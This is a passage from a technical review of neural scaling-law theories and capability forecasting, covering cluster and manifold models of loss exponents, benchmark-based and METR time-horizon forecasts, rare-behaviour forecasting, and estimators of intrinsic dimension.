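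The α of 1 is less secure than the dimension of 4 because it depends on how one ranks the clusters. Brill ranks them by the chance that a randomly chosen data point lies in a cluster of at least a given size, which gives large clusters extra weight. If each cluster counts once, the sizes fall only as k^(−2/3) under the same theory, too slowly for the quanta formula to apply.

#### Why one ratio decides between the two theories

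Even when the data form separate clusters, dimension can set the exponent, because each cluster is a small manifold. If a model uses n units of capacity for a cluster, its error on that cluster falls as n^(−c/d), where d is the cluster's intrinsic dimension (Brill writes D). As in the two versions of the manifold formula, the constant c is at least 2 for a model built from flat pieces and at least 4 for one built from sloping pieces.

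A model can use extra capacity to refine a cluster it has started to learn or to start a new one. The best allocation puts each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most, and the slower of the two processes then determines how fast the loss falls. If c/d is much larger than α, the model fits each cluster accurately with little capacity. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from clusters it has not started, so α_N = α. If c/d is much smaller than α, a few large clusters absorb most of the capacity, and the error within them sets the exponent, so α_N = c/d.

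| What grows | Frequency sets the exponent | Dimension sets the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | c/d well above α, giving α_N = α | c/d well below α, giving α_N = c/d |
| Data | c/d well above α/(1+α), giving α_D = α/(1+α) | c/d well below α/(1+α), giving α_D = c/d |

With Brill's values, c is 4 for a ReLU network and clusters have 4 dimensions, so c/d is 1. This equals α, so the network is on the boundary for model size. For data, the comparison is between 1 and 0.5, so frequency sets the exponent. If real clusters had 20 dimensions, which is within the range of published estimates for text, c/d would be 0.2 and dimension would set both exponents.

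Brill's model helps little with ranking capabilities by dimension, because it gives every cluster the same dimension and the same difficulty. Capabilities in the largest clusters improve first, and the order depends entirely on cluster size. Above the critical value there is only one surface, so separate tasks don't have separate dimensions. A forecaster could let the dimension vary between clusters. A capability in a large cluster of high dimension would then start to improve early but might take a long time to reach its threshold.

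The theory also predicts less sudden change than the quanta theory. In this account, a model learns many clusters in parallel, each gradually, so even a task that depends on a single cluster may show no visible jump.

#### The toy tests and later work

Brill tested the formulas on simulated data. Each dataset had up to 316 clusters of 300 to 30 million sites each, and the value to predict drifted at random from one site to the next. The learner was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a new point's value from the closest training point and has a c of 2. Brill tried 2,000 ways of dividing a fixed capacity among the clusters, and the best were close to the predicted division. Across 50 sets of simulations, the loss also followed the predicted curves for both model size and data.

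This is good evidence for the algebra but little evidence about real data or real networks. Brill gave the learner the exact distances between points and each point's cluster, which a neural network would have to learn. He also fitted a scale factor for every cluster. The tests used a c/d of 0.5, which covers the case where dimension limits α_N and the boundary case for α_D, but not the case that matches the quanta theory. Because he grew each cluster from a starting site, the simulation gave large clusters the same extra weight as his ranking did, so it could not expose a mistake in the ranking.

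The comparison with language models is inconclusive. The theory predicts a data exponent α_D of 0.5, compared with the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for Chinchilla. Brill takes the gap as a sign that language models could still use data more efficiently. That may be right, but the prediction is hard to refute if any lower exponent can be attributed to inefficiency. For model size, the theory predicts an exponent of 1 if a network's capacity is proportional to its parameter count and 0.387 if it is proportional to the network's width. The second is close to the measured 0.35, but Brill leaves open which conversion is correct.

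Later papers develop the model of the data more than the exponents. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) keeps the same two regimes, with separate clusters below the critical value and one dominant manifold above it. Brill and Carlson fix the data at the critical value and add a hierarchy, in which each cluster splits into smaller clusters with the same statistical properties, much as a class of animals splits into species. They trained neural networks on such data and could read the hidden categories from the networks' activations with a simple linear method. They aimed to provide realistic test data for interpretability tools, and their experiments don't test whether natural text has the same structure.

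### How far back the data let a model look

Cagnetta and colleagues start from text instead of an abstract space of inputs. An early word in a passage can help a model predict a much later one, but only if the training data are plentiful enough to reveal that the two are related. More data therefore lengthen the stretch of context that a model can use. Their derivation has four steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the smoothness β in the manifold formulas.)
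2. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces false correlations with a size proportional to D^(−1/2). A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than that, so the usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token, measured as its entropy given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit in proportion to n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable context from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

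The exponent for data is therefore

α_D = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Data needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times as much |

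They then trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate on both collections, although they had not fitted the predictions to the loss curves. The 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped with the predictions over most of the range of data sizes.

A more demanding test used a separate loss curve for each context length. The theory predicts that these curves will coincide when their axes are rescaled by known powers of n, and they approximately did on both collections. Of the four rivals, this theory has the best quantitative evidence from models trained on real text.

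The derivation also assumes that the length of usable context is the bottleneck, which requires models to learn quickly to make good use of the context within reach. Experiments on TinyStories support this assumption. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the error from poor use of available context fell faster than the loss as a whole. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would have much lower exponents.

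A forecaster who accepted the theory would expect fast improvement in subjects where correlations persist over long distances (a low β) and where more context removes a lot of uncertainty (a high γ). Estimating β only requires counting how often pairs of tokens occur at each distance. Estimating γ is harder because it requires a model already trained well on text from the subject. Two collections of general text don't show whether improvement would be faster in biology or code.

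The estimates may not be precise enough for a ranking. The predicted exponents for TinyStories and WikiText differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times the combined standard error. A forecaster with these two predictions alone could not be confident that loss falls faster on stories than on encyclopedia articles, even though the central estimates imply a threefold difference in the data needed to halve the excess loss.

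The theory covers only the case where data are scarce and models are large, so it gives no value for α_N. For dangerous capabilities, the short range of the tests is a more serious limitation. Even with the largest samples, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. A security flaw may depend on two functions that are thousands of tokens apart, and persuasion may build over a long conversation. The correlations in WikiText already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so a β measured over short distances may not hold over long ones. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory applies to current models, which train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

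### Power laws from data that have none

Michaud, Brill, Cagnetta and their colleagues trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the effect of removing the power law from the data.

Researchers made a random graph by linking 8,192 points with about 53,000 randomly placed connections. A random walk starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a neighbour chosen at random. Each point was a token and each walk a sentence, and small transformers learned to predict the next point. Nothing in these data follows a power law. All the points have a similar number of neighbours, and the correlation between steps of the walk fades exponentially.

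The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of α_N = 1.03 for model size and α_D = 0.75 for data. (Barkeshli and colleagues write α_D for the model-size exponent, because they hold the data fixed while measuring it, and β_N for the data exponent.) Power laws fitted the curves much better than exponentials, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and a twenty-fourth for data. On a smaller graph of about 1,000 points, both exponents were close to 0.67.

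The exponent for dataset size is less surprising than it sounds. Simply counting how often each point follows each other point would give an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, the variance-limited rate that Bahri and colleagues derived for any kind of data. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is lower than this baseline of 1. The exponent for model size is harder to explain, because counting has no equivalent of a larger model.

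#### From random walks to language

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on data increasingly close to real language: sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of word pairs in web text, text generated by a one-layer and a two-layer transformer, and the web text itself. They used entropy as a rough measure of complexity, since text with more structure is more predictable. The table translates their exponents.

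| Training data | Estimated entropy | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data clearly affect α_N, which falls by almost half between word pairs and the simplest generated text. After that it hardly changes, although the entropy continues to fall. This may be because a two-layer model cannot use the extra structure in real text. If α_N does depend on complexity, capabilities that rely on simple, short-range patterns should improve fastest as models grow.

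The exponents also depend on how the models are trained. All those in the table come from models trained with maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to the width of the network. With the standard method, and somewhat different context lengths and batch sizes, the α_N for web text was about 0.35 instead of 0.50. A forecaster who compared subjects across models trained in different ways could easily mistake an effect of training for a difference between the subjects.

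Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that the power law for model size comes from training. In their experiments, larger models could reach a given loss in fewer steps, which suggests that size makes good solutions easier to find. They add that small models often fall short because training fails to find the best parameters, even when the network could represent the answer. A perfect training method might therefore remove the power law. Theories that derive its exponent, α_N, from a network's capacity, including the manifold and quanta theories, would then be wrong about its cause.

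#### What the random graph implies for dimension

Barkeshli and colleagues write that the manifold explanation "appears to be inapplicable" to their data, because discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. This argument doesn't rule out the explanation for language, because Sharma and Kaplan place the manifold in a model's activations, where discrete text can still have continuous structure. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop in the activations even when the data have none.

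The objection is strong for the random graph, though. The next point depends only on the current one, so the model has to learn 8,192 separate cases. Because the links are random, one point's neighbours give almost no information about another's, and the network has no smooth function to approximate in finer detail. The quanta theory also fails here, because the connections are all about equally common and nothing favours learning them in any particular order. The usable context cannot grow either, since only the latest point matters.

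In two other models, scaling also comes from how a network stores information. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that superposition can produce a power law when the input features have no such structure. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from the previous one and has to compress its vocabulary into a limited number of dimensions, called its width. The paper derives how the model's error depends on its width, the size of the vocabulary and how unevenly words occur, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. In both models, the width of the network's representation limits performance,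 and the dimension of the data has no effect.

### Which rivals leave room for dimension

The source of error that shrinks most slowly eventually sets the exponent, just as the slowest-improving part does in a task made of several parts. Two theories can therefore both be right about their own source of error while only one of them predicts the loss, so some of the rival theories are easier to reconcile with the manifold theory than their formulas suggest.

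Brill's theory is the most compatible, since it includes the manifold formula and the conditions under which the formula applies. The text-statistics theory is partly compatible, because its loss includes a term for poor use of the available context, and dimension might govern how fast that term shrinks. In the TinyStories experiments, that term was not the bottleneck, so dimension would not have set α_D. Dimension could still set α_N, which the theory does not cover.

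In the quanta theory, intrinsic dimension plays no role as long as every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A natural extension would let complicated skills take up more parameters than simple ones. Frequency and dimension would then both affect the order in which models learn skills, and a forecaster would have to measure both.

The random-graph experiments rule out the manifold theory for random walks, but for language they show only that a power law is not evidence of a manifold. Superposition is a bigger problem for ranking subjects by dimension, because it could give every subject the same exponent, as in Liu and Gore's account.

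Published exponents cannot show which theory is right. The quanta formulas imply that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), but Havrilla and Liao derived the same relation from dimension, so testing it would not distinguish the two theories. The relation is also in some doubt. The original Chinchilla study reported an α_N of 0.34, which predicts an α_D of 0.25, fairly close to the reported 0.28. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, however, α_D is 0.37 and the prediction is 0.26. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict their quanta theory.

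In ordinary text, a skill's frequency and dimension vary together, so either might explain why models improve quickly on a subject. Researchers could separate the two by training models on data in which two skills are equally common but have different dimensions. Under the quanta theory, models should learn both skills at about the same time, whereas under the manifold theory, the loss should fall faster on the lower-dimensional skill.

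## The view that capabilities should be forecast from measured performance

A forecaster can see how fast models are improving without knowing why loss falls. Hundreds of models have published test scores, and success at a task is closer to what a safety team wants to know than loss on text is. The scores also reflect everything developers did to a model, including the post-training that theories of scaling mostly leave out. Anyone who forecast from intrinsic dimension would have to check the result against measured performance before relying on it, so it may be simpler to extrapolate from performance directly.

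### Predicting hard tasks from ordinary test scores

The obvious method, plotting test scores against training compute, works badly across developers because some get far more out of the same compute than others. Fitting a curve to a single family of models is also difficult, because a family usually has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided these problems by predicting performance on hard tasks from scores on easier ones. They used results from 77 models in 21 families on eight benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring) in subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

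The scores largely rose and fell together. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few weighted sums. One component, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. (These are dimensions along which models differ from each other, and have nothing to do with the intrinsic dimension of the data.)

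Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, though at different rates. Ten times as much compute raised it by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by 0.17 in the Pythia family. Success on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·S + c)))

S is the model's list of abilities, and the forecaster fits the weights w and the constant c to models that have already attempted the task.

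To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. The table shows the typical prediction errors in points out of 100, converted from mean squared errors.

| Task | Error when predicting from abilities | Error when predicting from training compute |
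|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. The method also worked for agents, AI systems that take many steps towards a goal. On one agent benchmark, the typical error was about 1.5 points for the strongest tenth of models, which included GPT-4. That group contained very few models, so the precision may be partly luck. Programming scores had the largest weight in the prediction, which suggests they could be an early indicator of code exploitation.

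The fitted curves also show which capability arrives first. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On that scale, a model needs about 40 times as much compute to reach 50% on Persian questions as on multiplication. A forecaster could not have predicted this gap from the rates of improvement alone, because the two curves are almost equally steep.

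The method predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others, so the model must already exist and have been tested on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues mostly used simple prompting and left fine-tuning and greater use of compute at inference to later work. Some benchmark questions may also have leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores.

### Predicting models that nobody has trained

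Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to predict the scores of a large model before anyone pays to train it. They assume that a few hidden skills drive all the benchmark scores and that each skill responds to scale in the same way in every family:

skill = family constant + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N)(log D)

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Only the constant differs between families, so one small model is enough to estimate it.

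Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model from one model family at a time, then predicted how the larger models would score on 12 benchmarks. The average errors were often lower than those of earlier methods, and they were similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted a separate curve to each benchmark. A few shared skills therefore seem to describe the benchmarks about as well as separate trends do.

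Reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the amount of training data, while knowledge depends strongly on both. A forecaster can therefore see that abilities improve at different rates without a theory of why. Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted Llama 3 70B's performance on code completion and on a test of emotional intelligence, with what they call decent accuracy. Reasoning was by far the most important skill for code, whereas the emotional intelligence test depended on both reasoning and knowledge. The skills may not be natural units, though. The team named them by looking at which benchmarks they affected, and a third skill, following instructions, no longer stood out when they fitted four skills instead of three.

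All five Sloth researchers also worked on its successor, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which treats the family constant as a random draw from a normal distribution. The framework can therefore give a range as well as a single figure for an untested model's score. The researchers prove that its estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows. When they applied it to hundreds of models, separate patterns for each skill described scaling better than a single overall law.

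A range is more useful than a point estimate to someone deciding which evaluation to build first, but it depends on the next model family resembling the previous ones. A new training method that greatly improved one skill could put a family well outside the range. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise warn that their most flexible version may not extrapolate to very different models.

### Measuring progress in human working time

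Benchmarks have a ceiling, and a score of 60% on one is hard to compare with 60% on another. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as a common scale. Its method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with an estimate of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

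chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time. A task of length h gives the model an even chance, so h is its 50% time horizon. The constant k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve is h/4^(1/k), or a quarter of h when k is 1.

The first set of tasks came from software engineering and research and took people between one second and 16 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, a tenfold increase each year, in METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable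 answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 160 hours, about a month of human work, in roughly nine months. Intrinsic dimension alone could not give a date, because it doesn't measure where models are now or how fast developers are scaling them.

#### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. This is because if every human time is off by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. Similarly, the fits to the Chinchilla data determined the exponent well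 but the prefactor poorly. Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires both the height of the line and its slope.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the growth in time horizons since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed the 30-minute mark.

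Even a good trend line can give a poor forecast if the trend changes. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too low.

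#### Why measurement is getting harder

The 95% confidence interval around that estimate of 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models were succeeding at nearly all of METR's tasks, which left few that could distinguish between strong models. Replacing the tasks is slow, because having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and the other 26 were estimates. By November, according to Kinniment and colleagues, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance no longer marks the top of the scale.

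The best data come from work that a computer can check, which is the more serious difficulty for ranking capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that this may not be true elsewhere, since developers have targeted both subjects and can easily use reinforcement learning where answers are easy to verify. METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Persuasion is probably more like these tasks than like debugging.

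Coding agents' success rates vary widely even within technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs trained models. Human time is an incomplete measure of difficulty if results differ this much between kinds of work.

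Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. He found that, at 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He attributes the gap partly to selection, because test designers favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But if a gap that large varied between subjects, it could easily change the order in which capabilities arrive.

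METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though the data are often less reliable. The method would be harder to apply to persuasion, because programming tasks that take a person longer are usually harder, but persuading someone in ten minutes may be harder than persuading them in two hours.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

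A model can appear safe when it gives no dangerous answers to a thousand test questions, yet still give one among the billions of queries that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, showed how to predict such failures from a small test.

Their method replaces a yes-or-no result with a probability. For each query, they calculate the chance that the model would give a particular harmful answer by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in that answer. This works even if the chance is one in a million and the model never produces the answer during testing.

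Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let p(n) be the probability for the riskiest of n queries. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to argue that

−log p(n) = C/n^k

which has the same form as the scaling law for excess loss. They fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in ten thousand. The exponent in the second case is two-thirds of that in the first (4 instead of 6), so the formula multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

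Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

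These forecasts predict how the same model will behave over more queries, not what a larger model will be able to do. They also assume that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers. A harmful answer may be rare because the model tends to refuse, rather than because it lacks the knowledge. Still, the approach could help forecast across models, because the probability of a harmful answer can rise from one in a billion to one in a million while the measured rate on every ordinary test is still zero.

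### When there is nothing to extrapolate

All these methods need some measurable success. If a model fails at all 100 attempts to write a working exploit, its true success rate could be anything up to about 3%. Another model might be a thousand times more capable and get the same score. An S-shaped curve fitted to scores that are all zero has no definite slope or midpoint, so it can't be used to forecast a date. Ruan and colleagues could forecast some abilities from models that scored only slightly above chance, but those models already had some measurable success.

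Extrapolation also doesn't explain why two trends differ. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, and a forecaster with only the old trend had no basis for predicting the change or for deciding whether persuasion would speed up too. Intrinsic dimension is meant to supply that basis. Forecasts based on it would probably have missed this change, though, because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, where the theory is weakest.

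Those who prefer to extrapolate from measured performance can reply that a capability rarely starts from nothing. A model that cannot exploit a real system may still find a planted flaw in a short program, and one that cannot finish a day-long task may manage the first ten minutes. METR's scale, for example, includes tasks of a few seconds, so even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, has a place on the trend. Programming scores predicted how well agents performed, and token probabilities can reveal a dangerous answer long before the model gives it.

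This reply is convincing for code exploitation, which divides naturally into easier versions with answers a computer can check. It is less convincing for biology if written questions are used in place of laboratory work, because a model could master the questions and still be unable to guide someone through a difficult procedure. The forecaster needs to know how the easier task relates to the dangerous one, and can learn this only from models that have already had some success at both.

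A theory based on dimension could avoid that requirement. It would use one formula for every subject, so if the formula worked on harmless tasks with plenty of data, researchers could apply it to a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown.

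## Whether a task's intrinsic dimension can be measured

A formula that works for every subject still needs each subject's intrinsic dimension as an input. Researchers can't count the dimensions of a body of text directly, so they estimate them from the distances between a finite number of points. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which points represent a task is much harder.

### Two estimators

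Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Halving the radius leaves half of a line, a quarter of a disc and about a millionth of a 20-dimensional ball. A point's nearest neighbours therefore tend to lie at nearly equal distances when the dimension is high and at quite different distances when it is low. The two main estimators infer the dimension from these distances.

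TwoNN needs only two neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁. The method assumes that the points are scattered at random, with a density that barely changes between a point and its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. For the ratio to exceed μ, it has to lie in the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which has a fraction μ^(−d) of the volume. Therefore

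share of ratios above μ = μ^(−d)

The density has cancelled out, so it can differ from one region of the data to another. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(share above μ) = d · ln μ

Plotting the left side against ln μ for every point in the sample should give a straight line through the origin with slope d.

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.06, 1.12, 1.28 and 1.50. With so few points, we can reasonably guess that four-fifths of all ratios are above 1.06, three-fifths are above 1.12, and so on.

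| Ratio μ | ln μ | Estimated share above | −ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 0.058 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 1.12 | 0.113 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 1.28 | 0.247 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| 1.50 | 0.405 | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The slope of the best line through the origin is the sum of the row-by-row products of the second and fourth columns, divided by the sum of the squares of the second column. That gives 0.950/0.242, or about 3.9, so the points appear to lie on a four-dimensional surface.

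Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel's maximum-likelihood method, published in 2004, makes the same assumptions but uses a point's k nearest neighbours. It finds the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable. If T_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

d = (k − 1) / Σ ln(T_k/T_i)

where the sum runs over the k − 1 closer neighbours. For neighbours at distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the three logarithms add up to 0.685, so d is 3/0.685, or 4.4. Researchers then average over all the points.

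With k set to 2, maximum likelihood uses the same ratios as TwoNN. For the four ratios in the table, it gives 4 divided by the sum of their logarithms, or 4.9 instead of 3.9. Two reasonable calculations can differ this much because four points are far too few. With 10,000 points, the random error would be only about 1%, so the main concern would be errors that a larger sample does not remove.

The choice of k is one source of such errors. More neighbours make the estimate steadier, but the density then has to stay constant over a larger region. Sharma and Kaplan report that maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the dimension when k is very small and underestimate it when k is large.

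### Why high dimensions are hard to measure

Sharma and Kaplan tested both estimators on artificial data with known dimensions from 2 to 128. The estimates were fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that. They were too low for points in a cube, probably because a point near an edge has no neighbours on one side. On a torus, which has no edges, the estimates stayed reasonably accurate around 100 dimensions and were sometimes too high. Nobody knows which shape a language model's activations resemble, so there is no standard correction.

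Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that estimates fall much further below the true dimension as it rises. The TwoNN formula suggests why large dimensions are hard to measure. In d dimensions, the median ratio of a point's second-neighbour distance to its first-neighbour distance is 2^(1/d), which is 1.19 in four dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.008 in 90. In 90 dimensions the second neighbour is typically less than 1% farther away than the first, so a slight curve in the surface or a slight change in density can outweigh that difference.

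Errors of this kind are bad for a ranking because they make high-dimensional tasks look more alike than they are and slow tasks look faster than the theory implies.

### Turning text into points

Pieces of text have no distances between them until a trained model converts them into activations. Havrilla and Liao ran a random stretch of 1,024 tokens from each document through a model and kept the final-layer activations of 32 random tokens. They shuffled the activations from all the documents, split them into batches of 4,096 and applied the maximum-likelihood method with 20 neighbours. Sharma and Kaplan took only the last token of each of 10,000 passages and relied mainly on TwoNN.

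Two other studies sampled text differently. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) measured intrinsic dimension across the tokens of one text at a time. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measured it across the last tokens of multiple-choice questions, in 28 models.

| Study | Points measured | Estimated dimension |
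|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | 1,024 tokens from one passage | about 7 |
| Sharma and Kaplan | Last token of 10,000 passages | over 90 |
| Havrilla and Liao | 32 tokens from each document | about 13 to 20 |
| Pedashenko and colleagues | Tokens of a single text | about 5 to 15 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of multiple-choice questions | about 5 to 37 |

The first two rows come from the same GPT-2 model. Sharma and Kaplan concluded that the data manifold probably has a different structure at different scales and that a single dimension may not describe it well. The subject, style and vocabulary are largely fixed within a passage, so the activations have few ways to vary, but all three can change between passages.

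Sampling may also explain part of the gap between Havrilla and Liao's figures and the estimate of 90. They took many tokens from each document, so some neighbours may come from the same passage. They also used more neighbours, which tends to lower the estimate.

#### Larger models

The estimate also depends on which model processes the text and how much text comes before each token. When Havrilla and Liao measured The Pile, a large public collection of training text, the estimated dimension rose from 15.56 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.02 with a 12.8-billion-parameter one. On another collection, doubling the width of the activations raised the estimate from 15.56 to 18.68. The estimate fell from 15.86 for tokens with very little text before them to 12.9 for those with about 1,000 preceding tokens.

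Havrilla and Liao call the estimates fairly stable, and for many purposes they are, but a forecast magnifies the differences between them. Under Sharma and Kaplan's formula, halving the excess loss on the same text takes about 15 times as many parameters if the dimension is 15.56 and 32 times as many if it is 20.02.

Image models show the opposite trend. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the local dimension of activations fell as models grew, with a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The dimension was also lower in models trained on larger image collections. They did not test language models, and Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension of text rises slightly with model size. The trends may therefore differ because images differ from text, or because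 the two were sampled differently.

Either trend is a problem for the theory, which predicts that all models within the range of the power law share one dimension. If the dimension falls with scale, a forecast from a small model will underestimate the rate of improvement, and if it rises, the forecast will overestimate it. To correct for scale, a forecaster would first have to find out which trend applies to the subject.

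#### Layers

Most researchers measure the final layer because the model makes its prediction from it. Results for the other layers vary. In GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan found a roughly constant dimension after the first layer. Joshi and colleagues found that it rises through the early layers, peaks and then falls, while *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes an hourglass pattern. That paper also cites statistical tests in which the model's token vectors, before any processing, did not form a manifold.

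Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers shows that something is wrong with the estimators. Almost every layer of a neural network is Lipschitz, so it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot spread a line out into a sheet, so the true dimension can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rose in image networks and in Llama, Mistral and Pythia language models. A constant bias could not produce that pattern, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

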